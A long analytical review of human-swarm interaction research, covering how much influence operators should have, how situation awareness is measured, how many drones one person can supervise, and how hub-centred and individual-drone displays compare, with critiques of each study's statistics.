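Every operator used the baseline last and faced its easy decisions before its hard ones. By the time they reached the hard ones, they had spent about 50 minutes supervising swarms, plus three practice sessions. Practice may explain some of the baseline's accuracy and low workload, as Cody and colleagues acknowledge for the workload ratings. Practice can't easily explain why the baseline was slow, since it normally makes people faster. The comparison between the original and corrected models doesn't have this problem, because half the operators used each one first.

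The baseline's lead over the corrected model was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 123 correct out of 139 hard decisions for the baseline and 127 out of 156 for the corrected model. If the decisions were independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point in the corrected model's favour to 15 in the baseline's. The experiment was too small to tell whether full human control is noticeably more accurate or just slower.

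Professionals might issue commands faster than these young, briefly trained volunteers, which would help the baseline most, or they might know when to leave a swarm alone.

A more important gap is that nobody tested a simple computer program in the operator's place. The interface showed target values as shades of green, and the scoring ignored distance, so much of the job was finding the brightest target in range and pushing the swarm towards it. A program could do this for all four swarms at once. The operators' success shows the benefit of comparing targets on a single map, but is weak evidence that this needs human judgement. A person has a clearer advantage when they know something the drones don't, or can tell that the display is wrong.

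### How much influence should the operator have?

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) varied both the operator's influence and the accuracy of the display. One swarm of 100 simulated robots had to choose the best site, using a different model of honeybee behaviour. Operators influenced the swarm by placing beacons on a map. Each beacon attracted robots exploring nearby and drew some robots out of the hub to search around it.

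An operator could have eight beacons active at once in the high-influence version and one in the low-influence version. A third version also allowed one, but its software limited how many robots could leave towards the beacon before others had returned from that direction. Each of the 36 participants used one version in three trials of about 16 minutes. The map's site information was accurate in one trial, left out the best site in another, and gave the wrong quality for most or all sites in the third. Operators could check the map against reports from returning robots.

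The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| Low | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| Limited by software | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs, and operators improved the overall result at every level of influence. Low influence worked best when the map was accurate, and high influence when it was incomplete or wrong.

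Operators with an accurate map did better with less influence over the swarm, because too many beacons could stop the robots from reaching agreement. In four of the twelve trials with high influence and an accurate map, the swarm made no decision before time ran out. With a poor map, extra beacons were more useful because operators could send robots to several places to check what was there.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, with only twelve trials in each combination. In the statistical test, the effect of influence depended on the quality of the information (p = 0.024). But only eight of the 36 comparisons between individual combinations were significant, and none of those eight compared high with low influence under the same kind of information. It is plausible that good information calls for less influence, but testing this would require a larger experiment.

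A swarm can also perform better when the operator delays their input. Ashcraft and colleagues relate their work to this effect, which is called "neglect benevolence". Roundtree and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which people moved a swarm through spaces full of obstacles. The swarm needed their help, but it performed worse when they controlled it so much that its own algorithm could not take effect.

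The limiting software was meant to protect the swarm from bad input, and it worked with simulated operators. One simulated operator always placed beacons on whichever site the map listed as best. When the map's site ratings were wrong, the swarm found the best site in none of 30 runs with high operator influence and in 11 of 30 with the software. With real people, the software had the worst overall record. People could change their minds when the robots' reports contradicted the map, so they probably needed less restraint than that simulated operator. The software also left them with too little influence to break a tie when the swarm split between two similar sites.

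Strong influence is still dangerous when the operator lacks a crucial fact. In another simulation, Ashcraft and colleagues surrounded the best site with hazards that destroyed robots, and a simulated operator who didn't know about them kept using beacons to call the swarm there. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the beacons attracted only passing explorers, but at least 80% with stronger beacons that also drew robots out of the hub.

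The participants spent most of their time trying to get the swarm to agree, and the paper suggests that letting them make the final choice would have saved time with little effect on accuracy. The *decide* command in the four-swarm experiment gives operators roughly this power, but only after a sizable share of the drones support the target. This requirement protects against ill-informed orders without limiting the operator's other actions.

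### Using people as a source of information

Another way to share the work is to let the swarm allocate targets and ask people for information the drones lack. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, built a search-and-rescue simulation of this arrangement. By default, five drones divide twelve possible casualties among themselves to minimize energy use. As a drone approaches a location, its camera image becomes clearer, and the person can mark it as "casualty" or "no casualty" before the drone arrives. If the person answers early, the drone can skip the rest of the journey and go to another location sooner.

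The person can also reassign drones, but they contribute mainly by deciding which locations still need a visit. This division of work makes sense if people recognise casualties in blurred images better than the software does. Hunt and colleagues expected even untrained users to beat the autonomous swarm, but they reported no measurements to confirm this.

Their scoring rule could also reward fast guessing over careful judgement. It multiplies the number of classifications per minute by the share that are correct. Someone who makes six guesses a minute and gets half of them right scores 3.0, while someone who makes three careful judgements a minute and gets 95% of them right scores 2.85. The rule also counts a missed casualty and a false alarm as equally bad, which few rescuers would accept.

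### When stepping in helps and when it does harm

Evidence from other kinds of robot suggests that operators help mainly in a few situations. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran twelve half-hour missions in which three or four ground robots searched a course for objects. Two expert operators each ran three missions with full control and three in which they could only confirm what the robots had found. The teams found 90 of 96 objects with operator control and 81 without it, but the operators reported a higher workload when in control.

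Most of that difference came from one pair of missions, in which the robots found 14 objects with an operator and 7 without, because the autonomous robots couldn't get past a narrow gap. Across the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator and 74 without. An operator who could recognise that one problem would have provided most of the benefit. Stepping in at the wrong time can also cause damage. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the autonomy took control and made the robots roll over.

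Operators seem to need experience to know when to leave a robot alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and allowed them to redirect it once in each of four scenarios. After being redirected by intermediate or experienced users, robots covered significantly more area than a robot left alone. Novices intervened earliest, and their robots showed no significant gain. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experts, while the intermediate group was much less confident.

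The robot did better alone in the scenario where its only serious mistake came near the end. The one-intervention rule probably hurt people's results here, because anyone who intervened early could not correct that mistake. A swarm operator can issue another command, although an early mistake still matters if the swarm commits to a choice before the operator notices it.

Even people familiar with controlling robots often make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight such people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, but their action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The operators in the four-swarm experiment had an easier job in one respect, because they could see on the screen which targets were better and didn't have to work this out from the swarm's behaviour.

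Most participants in the tunnel study, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a user study of such requests, in which people respond to alerts from a robot exploring outdoors while also checking the objects it has detected. In the experiment by Cody and colleagues, the closest thing to an alert was a blue outline that the interface drew around a target once its support passed 30%. An operator looking at another part of the screen could miss it.

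## How is situation awareness measured, and does it survive larger swarms?

Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels, and the four-swarm task includes a question for each. An operator who fails at the first level overlooks the blue outline around a target and may let a swarm commit to a bad choice. At the second level, the operator might see the outline but misjudge the target. At the third, the operator might judge the target correctly but expect the swarm to take longer than it does.

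| Level | Question about the allocation | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which swarm is investigating this target? | To have read the display |
| 2. Comprehension | Which target is best for this swarm? | To combine value, range and the other swarms' options |
| 3. Projection | Which swarm will decide next? | To know how quickly support is building in each swarm |

The higher levels depend on the lower ones. An operator who hasn't noticed that Hub II is investigating target A can't work out that Hub I should leave A alone. But an operator can see everything on the screen and still draw the wrong conclusion.

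The comprehension question is hard to score. An experimenter who accepts only a swarm's highest-value target as the right answer would penalise an operator who was saving that target for another swarm, as in the two-hub example. On projection questions, even a well-informed operator will sometimes predict wrongly, because chance events can affect a swarm's choice until late in the process.

### Freezing the task, interrupting it or asking afterwards

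The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screen and asks the operator about the situation. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records, which gives an objective score for each level of situation awareness.

SAGAT works only in simulations. Hussein and Abbass point out that freezing would interrupt a real mission, and that nobody would know the correct answers in advance. SAGAT may also underrate an operator who uses the display as a memory aid. Someone supervising four swarms and sixteen targets might do well by knowing where to look, but be unable to recall each target's support once the screen goes dark.

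Researchers can also put probe questions to the operator while the task continues, as Roundtree and colleagues did with the four swarms. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a standard version of this approach, the experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long the operator takes to give it.

Answering live questions gives the operator a second task. The swarms keep recruiting while the operator answers, and one of them may commit. A slow answer might mean the operator had lost track, or only that they were issuing a command or looking at the other side of the map. A question can also change the awareness it is meant to measure, because an operator who is asked about Target 9 will look at it. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) raises both objections, that live questions intrude on the main task and direct people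 to the relevant information.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids interruptions by asking people to rate themselves after the task. They rate their understanding of the situation ($U$), the demand it made on their attention ($D$) and the supply of attention they had available ($S$). The score is

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

If an operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 3 and supply at 5, the SART score is 7. If demand rises to 6 and nothing else changes, the score drops to 4, although the operator reports understanding the situation just as well. SART therefore mixes awareness with workload. It also can't detect what operators don't know they missed, since someone who never noticed that a swarm had switched targets may feel well informed.

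Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies to compare measures that freeze the task to ask questions with measures that ask while it continues. When researchers expected a difference in awareness, SAGAT, which freezes the task, detected it 94% of the time, compared with 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM, both of which ask questions live. SPAM also interfered with the task in 40% of the studies examined, although it predicted performance as well as SAGAT did.

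These figures favour a method that Endsley invented. The 94% also covers only studies that used SAGAT as prescribed, and the figure for all SAGAT studies was 85.5%. Freezing still looks like the better choice in a simulator. Live questions are more useful when the task cannot stop, provided the experimenter checks whether they affect performance.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used freezes and self-ratings to test how awareness changes with the number of drones. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D city. In separate seven-minute sessions, they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting the surfaces of five buildings. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots relaunched them after charging, took over when they lost GPS and could change their routes. Each drone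 had its own assignment, so they formed a fleet rather than a swarm that makes collective decisions.

The experimenters froze each session three times and asked about the drones' status and the mission's progress. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone status: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
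| Drone status: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mission progress: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission progress: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission progress: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART, −5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |
| Workload (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The clearest change came between 5 and 10 drones, when pilots became much worse at reporting how many drones had stopped and why. The slight recovery at 15 drones means little with only six pilots, especially as their perception scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.37). Pilots with larger fleets also had more incidents to track, because the simulator gave each drone the same chance of losing GPS. At the paper's estimated rate of 0.4 GPS errors per drone per session, pilots could expect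 two errors with 5 drones and six with 15.

To measure projection, Xu and colleagues asked pilots to estimate how many drones would stop in the next minute, and gave credit when the estimate fitted the pilot's stated reason. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that 61% of the predictions came true. If every pilot answered at all three freezes, the drop from 0.83 to 0.61 means that credited answers fell from 15 to 11 out of 18.

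Results for mission awareness were mixed. Perception improved with more drones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the live 3D scans on the display. The perception question may also have become easier. Pilots had to name the buildings where drones were working, and there were only five buildings. The software spread the drones out, so with 15 of them a pilot could name every building and probably score well. The comprehension question may have become harder, because pilots had to say how many buildings had finished surfaces and larger fleets finished more surfaces.

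The drop in output per drone is also ambiguous. Multiplying output per drone by fleet size gives about 198 points covered with 5 drones, 382 with 10 and 482 with 15, out of 532 available. The largest fleet had few points left to cover, which could have lowered its output per drone even if supervision had been perfect. If the aim was to inspect as much as possible in seven minutes, the 15-drone session had the best result, despite having the worst self-rated awareness.

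Pilots planned routes and took manual control more often with 5 drones than with 15, when they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones so that they could monitor each group as a unit.

The operator of four swarms already has such groups, and doesn't need to know which drones have stopped as long as each swarm has enough working drones to explore and reach a decision. Going from 5 to 15 drones is most like going from 5 to 15 swarms, which the FleetScape results suggest would be difficult. The results don't suggest that a swarm of 200 drones is harder to supervise than one of 50.

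### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Swarm size can also change during a mission, as robots fail or join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the previous swarm size affects how people cope with the current one. Its 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

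In the first study, 16 participants watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. The swarm size stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the size had not changed, participants usually rated their workload the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. For example, a swarm of 12 tended to feel easier after a swarm of 10 than after one of 14. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

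The second study had 18 participants and used swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes in swarm size of 4 to 16 drones. The workload pattern remained for changes of 4 but disappeared for larger ones, while accuracy became more sensitive to changes in size. People identified the missing drone less often when the swarm grew by 8 than when its size stayed the same, and more often when it shrank by 8.

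Hunt and colleagues explain the small-change results as "workload residue" that persists after a harder clip, and suggest that a large change resets the operator. A simpler explanation is that people's ratings stay close to the last one they gave unless the new clip is obviously different. People would then rate a swarm of 12 as easier after a swarm of 10 and harder after a swarm of 14, even without any lingering mental effort.

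The reset explanation also fits poorly with the original hypothesis that larger jumps would move workload further from the no-change baseline. The differences in workload shrank instead, yet the paper counts this as support. It reports no significance tests, so some of the patterns could be noise.

If the results hold up, they support adding robots a few at a time, because a sudden large increase reduced accuracy and several participants described such jumps as stressful. A large decrease seems to do no harm. However, the experiment measured whether people noticed a missing drone, which a real system could report automatically. It didn't test whether they understood what the swarm was doing or could predict what it would do next.

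Difficulty can also increase with group size without any sudden change. *From One to Many* (2024) reports that participants found a task harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions, and that their emotional arousal rose.

### Does better awareness lead to better results?

Situation awareness is useful only if it improves decisions, since an operator could know what a swarm is doing and still fail to influence it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from many kinds of work, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

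*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same link in a swarm search task. Each of 31 participants used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find one target in five minutes. Messages warned of hazards the robots could not detect, and the participant marked those areas on the map so the robots would avoid them. The participant could also swipe to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. Each task stopped twice for 14 SAGAT questions and ended with a SART questionnaire. The hazards appeared at scattered points in one task, moved in another and spread in a third. Participants then repeated all three tasks.

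In the repeated tasks, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their working robots closer to the target (correlation −0.61). With 31 people, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.3 to −0.8, so the link could be weak or strong. Perception and projection each had a correlation of about −0.6 with distance, compared with −0.32 for comprehension. The weak result for comprehension may not apply to target allocation, because this task had only one target.

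SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance. The paper gives the correlation between SART and SAGAT as −0.51 but describes it as positive, so it is unclear whether people who knew more also felt better informed. Either way, SART self-ratings could not replace the SAGAT questions for predicting who would do well.

Awareness may not have caused the better results. Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the repeated tasks partly because these had more significant correlations, which makes the link look more consistent than it was. Between the first and second attempts, the typical distance to the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 m with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 m with moving ones. Overall awareness did not change significantly in either case, so something else must have caused much of the change in performance.

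Success may also have made the questions easier to answer. According to the companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), the tablet showed only a rough search area until a robot reached the target, and then revealed the exact location. Knowing that location counted as part of perception, so a participant whose robots found the target early would have had more information when the questions came.

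The companion paper also reports that at least one robot ended up closer to the target in 98% of tasks, and that more than half of the robots reached it in nearly 67%. These figures are for people and robots working together. Because the robots could also search without help, measuring what the participants added would require a comparison with an unassisted swarm.

### Using touch as well as sight

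Operators usually get most of their information through their eyes, so one way to support awareness is to use another sense. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 people and a vest containing 40 small vibrating motors. Each participant monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone, while up to three others converged on it. A vibration on the back showed a hazard's direction. In the drone task, a vibration on the chest or abdomen showed that the hazard was above or below.

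| Self-rated awareness (SART) | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

Across both tasks, people rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. The benefit looks larger for the drone, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Wang and colleagues used ten questions on a ten-point scale, for a maximum score of 67, so their scores are not comparable with those from FleetScape, where pilots answered three questions on a seven-point scale, for a maximum of 13.

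The vest-only result shows the weakness of self-ratings. With the screens off, participants received information only about the approaching hazards, so they had little way of knowing what they were missing. They also had to report how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, which could have provided an objective test, but the analysis covers only the ratings. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the demand and supply parts of SART overlap with workload, and they recommend examining the three parts separately. When they did, only understanding differed significantly between the arrangements, and it was highest with the vest and screens together.

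There is some objective evidence that touch can help with swarms. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which operators received signals about a swarm through colours, written and spoken messages, and vibrations. The operators identified and responded to the signals with 99.9% accuracy. In the four-swarm task, a vibration could alert the operator that a swarm was close to committing, but the operator would still have to look at the map to judge whether the swarm had chosen well.

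### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise adequately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula,

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

where neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 80/20, or 4. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to help three others.

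Published estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots diminished after about eight, but also reports tasks with no such plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that put the number between eight and twelve.

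FleetScape shows how much the answer depends on the operator's task. Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds on average, for about 24.8 seconds each time, which gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones per operator. They call this an upper bound because the simulator left out delays and other problems that would occur in real flights.

On the same figures, each drone takes about 9.4% of the pilot's time, so five would take 47% and ten would take 94%. Since problems don't arise at even intervals, a pilot with ten drones would often have several waiting for attention and little time to watch the rest. This fits the sharp drop in awareness between 5 and 10 drones.

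The pilots managed fifteen drones even though the estimated work added up to 141% of a pilot's time. This was probably possible because about half of that work was changing routes to improve coverage, which pilots could skip. Without the route changes, the same calculation gives a fan-out of about 22, double the earlier figure, with the same drones and display.

Single operators have supervised more than 100 robots in field trials, but one command can direct a whole swarm, so it makes more sense to count swarms than drones. In the baseline version of the four-swarm task, each swarm needed a command about every 45 seconds. If reading the display and issuing a command took 9 seconds, one person could handle five such swarms. Replacing the repeated *investigate* commands with a single one would roughly triple that number if decisions took as long as before.

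The formula also treats robots as independent, but an operator of several swarms must compare their options. Each extra swarm adds its own commands and makes the existing decisions harder, so the real limit for allocating targets is probably lower than the formula gives.

A designer can raise fan-out by building swarms that need attention less often, but this may weaken the operator's awareness. Hussein and Abbass cite a study in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as its autonomy increased. Interaction time should include the time an operator needs to catch up with a neglected swarm. Otherwise, the fan-out formula can give a high value for a system whose operator no longer knows which swarm is about to decide.

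## Does showing hubs instead of individual drones help the operator?

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays for operators controlling four swarms. The individual-drone display is a map with a moving mark for every drone. The hub-centred display leaves out the drones and shows each swarm as one icon at its hub. Operators did the same task with both displays and had the same three commands.

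### Two views of the same swarms

The individual-drone display shows 800 drones as small marks on a city map. A drone is yellow while uncommitted, green while it favours a target, and blue once it has committed or set off. Rectangles mark the hubs, numbered I to IV, and the targets, numbered 0 to 15. A target is white when a drone first finds it and turns green after two drones have assessed it, with a brighter green for a higher value. As support for a target builds, streams of green drones form between it and the hub, so the operator can see the change without reading a number.

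The hub-centred display shows none of this traffic. Each hub icon has four quadrants, labelled U (uncommitted), F (favouring), C (committed) and X (executing, or moving to the chosen target). The more drones in a state, the brighter its quadrant. Each target icon has a green upper half for value and a blue lower half for support, and each half gets brighter as its number rises. A blue outline marks 30% support. When the swarm sets off, the outlines of the hub and target turn green, and the hub's outline moves across the map to the new site.

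The blue half shows how much support the target has from the swarm that favours it most, but not which swarm that is. In the two-hub example, target A is in range of both hubs, so a bright blue half could mean that Hub I is about to take A, which the operator should prevent, or that Hub II is about to, which the operator should encourage.

The operator can right-click a target to open a pop-up window with each swarm's percentage of support. Right-clicking a hub opens a window that shows how many of its drones are in each state. Both displays have these windows, and both let the operator left-click a hub to outline the targets within its range.

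### What operators knew and what they chose

The hub-centred results come from the 28 people Cody and colleagues tested at Vanderbilt University, and include only their trials with the corrected algorithm. The individual-drone results come from a separate experiment at Oregon State University with the same algorithm. It had 33 participants, but the researchers excluded five, four of them because of software failures, leaving 28. The analysis covers each person's first twelve decisions, or 336 per display.

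During each trial, operators also answered twelve probe questions, a minute apart. They had to say, for example, which swarms were investigating Target 3 (perception), which swarm had reached majority support for Target 7 (comprehension) and whether support for Target 1 would decrease (projection).

| | Individual-drone display | Hub-centred display |
|---|---|---|
| Probe questions correct, all | 65.3% | 89.9% |
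| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Correct choices, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Correct choices, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Correct choices, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Average decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |
| Average value of chosen target | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Correct choices with no operator | 73.7% | 74.6% |
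| Average decision time with no operator | 4.80 min | 4.79 min |

The hub-centred group did significantly better on all measures of awareness, correct choices and time. Only the difference in the average value of the chosen target was not significant.

The last two rows come from simulations of the swarms without an operator. Compared with those simulations, operators with the individual-drone display shortened each decision by half a minute but raised the success rate by only about 1 percentage point. Operators with the hub-centred display shortened each decision by 0.8 minutes and raised the success rate by about 14 points.

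Roundtree and colleagues report even the 1-point gain as highly significant, but their test is misleading. It ranks single human decisions, each scored 0 or 100, against simulation scores that appear to be averages over repeated runs. The median is 100 for the human decisions and 70 for the simulated ones, so the test could show a significant difference even if the success rates were equal. With 336 decisions, a 75% success rate has a margin of error of at least 4 or 5 points, so a 1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

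The small difference in target value is compatible with the large difference in success. If a wrong choice reduced target value by about the same amount with either display, the averages imply a reduction of roughly 13 points on the 100-point scale. Avoiding such a mistake in about one decision out of seven raises the average by less than 2 points. The display therefore matters most when only the best target is acceptable. If a target worth 80 is acceptable in place of one worth 94, much of the advantage disappears.

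### Could something other than the display explain the gap?

The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two displays. The groups came from different universities and used different software and monitors. The researchers also did not know the screen sizes in the hub-centred study.

In simulations without an operator, the swarms chose correctly almost equally often in both studies and took the same time, so the change of software doesn't seem to have made the task harder. The measured differences between the groups are also unlikely to explain the result, because they favored the individual-drone group. Its members rated themselves higher on video-game skill (4.6 against 3.6 out of 7) and scored slightly higher on the mental rotation test (12.4 against 10.9 out of 24), though neither difference was significant.

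A more serious problem is that the groups had different amounts of practice. Everyone in the individual-drone group used the corrected algorithm in their first trial, but half of the hub-centred group had already completed a trial of about 20 minutes with the original algorithm. This probably helped them, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap in correct choices. Even if the practised half had made no mistakes, the other half would have needed a success rate of about 77% to produce the group's average, which is slightly above the individual-drone group's 75%.

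The displays also differed in more than whether they showed individual drones. Only the hub-centred display showed support on the target icons, outlined a target at 30% support and animated the hub's move. On the individual-drone display, committed and moving drones were the same blue. Operators using it often mixed up the hubs' Roman numerals with the targets' ordinary numbers. A map of individual drones with letters for the hubs and a warning outline at 30% might have worked much better.

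An earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe supports this possibility. It compared a plain display of robots' positions with one based on Gestalt principles, which describe how people see separate items as groups. Participants who used the Gestalt-based display were quicker to learn when to command the swarm. Designers can therefore improve a display without replacing the robots with a single icon.

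The comparison is good evidence that this hub-centred display worked better than this individual-drone display, but much weaker evidence that hiding the individual drones was the reason. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to displays that run in the same software and differ in only one feature.

### Pop-up windows, clutter and mental effort

The hub-centred display was slightly more cluttered than the individual-drone display, even though it did not show the 800 drones. Roundtree and colleagues measured clutter as the share of the screen that objects cover. While operators were answering probe questions, clutter averaged 31.4% with the hub-centred display and 30.1% with the individual-drone display.

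The hub-centred screen showed no drones but was still fuller than the screen with individual drones, because its operators had more pop-up windows open. By the researchers' pixel counts, all 800 drones together cover about 2.5% of the screen and a single target window covers 1.6%, so operators using the hub-centred screen must have had two or three more windows open on average. They opened target windows less often than the other group but left them up for longer. The window for the target that the swarm eventually chose was open for 31% of the decision time on the hub-centred screen and 22% on the other.

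These extra windows don't seem to have done harm, since the group with the fuller screens also answered more questions correctly. Area is a crude measure of clutter because a window of useful numbers counts the same as a cloud of moving marks that hides a target. The calculation also counted every window in full, even if it overlapped something else, and assumed the same screen size for both groups.

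The probe questions may have encouraged operators to use the windows. Sixteen of the 24 questions across the two trials relied on information in the windows, and questions came at regular intervals, so operators could have kept windows open to be ready for the next one. With the individual-drone display, operators who clicked on more target windows in the 15 seconds before a comprehension question were more likely to answer it correctly (correlation 0.37).

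Some of the hub-centred group's higher awareness may therefore have come from the windows, which both displays offered, rather than the icons. Streams of drones might have given the other group a general sense of what was happening, so they felt less need to check the numbers. If the hub-centred group did rely on the windows, the icons were partly inadequate, because operators had to keep opening conventional windows to learn which swarm supported a target, the information that matters most in dividing targets among swarms.

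The hub-centred display was also more mentally demanding, scoring 23.6 against 19.3 on the workload questionnaire. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators had to work harder to understand what a swarm was doing when they couldn't see its drones move. Operators using the hub-centred display rejected the highest-value target somewhat more often, though the difference was not significant.

The paper nevertheless reports a lower overall workload for the hub-centred display, at 57.1 against 62.1 for the individual-drone display. All the difference comes from one item, in which people rate their own performance. Without it, the totals are 52.0 for the hub-centred display and 51.5 for the individual-drone display. The hub-centred group reported less physical demand, time pressure and frustration, but their higher scores for mental demand and effort cancelled this out.

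The researchers probably also read the performance item backwards. The individual-drone group scored 10.7 on it and the hub-centred group 5.1, which the researchers took to mean that the individual-drone group felt more successful. But the item counts towards workload, so a higher score should mean that people thought they had done worse. That interpretation fits the questionnaire after the trial, in which the hub-centred group rated their ability to choose the best target slightly higher.

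One argument for the hub-centred display is that it may make individual ability less important. People who scored higher on mental rotation answered somewhat more probe questions correctly with the individual-drone display, though the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.27), and there was no such link with the hub-centred display. The researchers also say that working memory mattered less with the hub-centred display, but only the individual-drone group took the working memory test, so the two displays can't be compared on this.

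### Two displays and two algorithms

The best display might depend on how much the swarm decides by itself. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* examines this by adding the trials in which the same 56 people used the baseline, where a swarm can't reach a decision without the operator. It extends the analysis of the two existing experiments rather than repeating them independently, so it has the same weaknesses.

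| | Individual drones, corrected algorithm | Hubs, corrected algorithm | Individual drones, baseline | Hubs, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Correct choices, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 95.9% |
| Correct choices, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 88.5% |
| Average decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min | 5.67 min | 5.32 min |
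| Probe questions correct, all | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| *Investigate* commands per decision | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

Roundtree and colleagues conclude that no single combination of display and algorithm was best. The hub-centred display was fastest with the corrected algorithm and most accurate with the baseline. Operators predicted the swarms' next steps better with the corrected algorithm, whichever display they used, but noticed the swarms' current state better with the baseline.

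This conclusion reflects the algorithms more than the displays. With either algorithm, the hub-centred group chose correctly more often, answered more probe questions correctly and had shorter average decision times, although with the baseline the time difference was significant only for easy decisions. The individual-drone display did better mainly on usability, because its operators had less clutter on the screen and issued fewer *abandon* and *decide* commands. Fewer windows and commands are advantages only if they are good in themselves, and in these experiments the group that used more of them usually got better results.

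Operators in the hub-centred group were also much more often in the middle of an action when a probe question arrived. With the corrected algorithm, 47% of questions interrupted an action in this group, compared with 13% in the individual-drone group. The hub-centred operators went on to complete about 99% of their interrupted actions. The frequent interruptions evidently didn't stop them from keeping track of the swarms.

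The hub-centred display's higher mental demand disappears when operators use the baseline, probably because they don't have to work out from the brightness of a few icons what a self-recruiting swarm has been doing. The display may therefore need to show more of the swarm's activity as the swarm becomes more autonomous.

Full control seems to have helped with hard decisions only when operators had the hub-centred display. With the baseline instead of the corrected algorithm, the success rate was 7 points higher in the hub-display group but nearly 6 points lower in the individual-drone group. The paper doesn't test whether these two changes differ. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −1 to 27 points for the difference between the changes, so the pattern could be due to chance.

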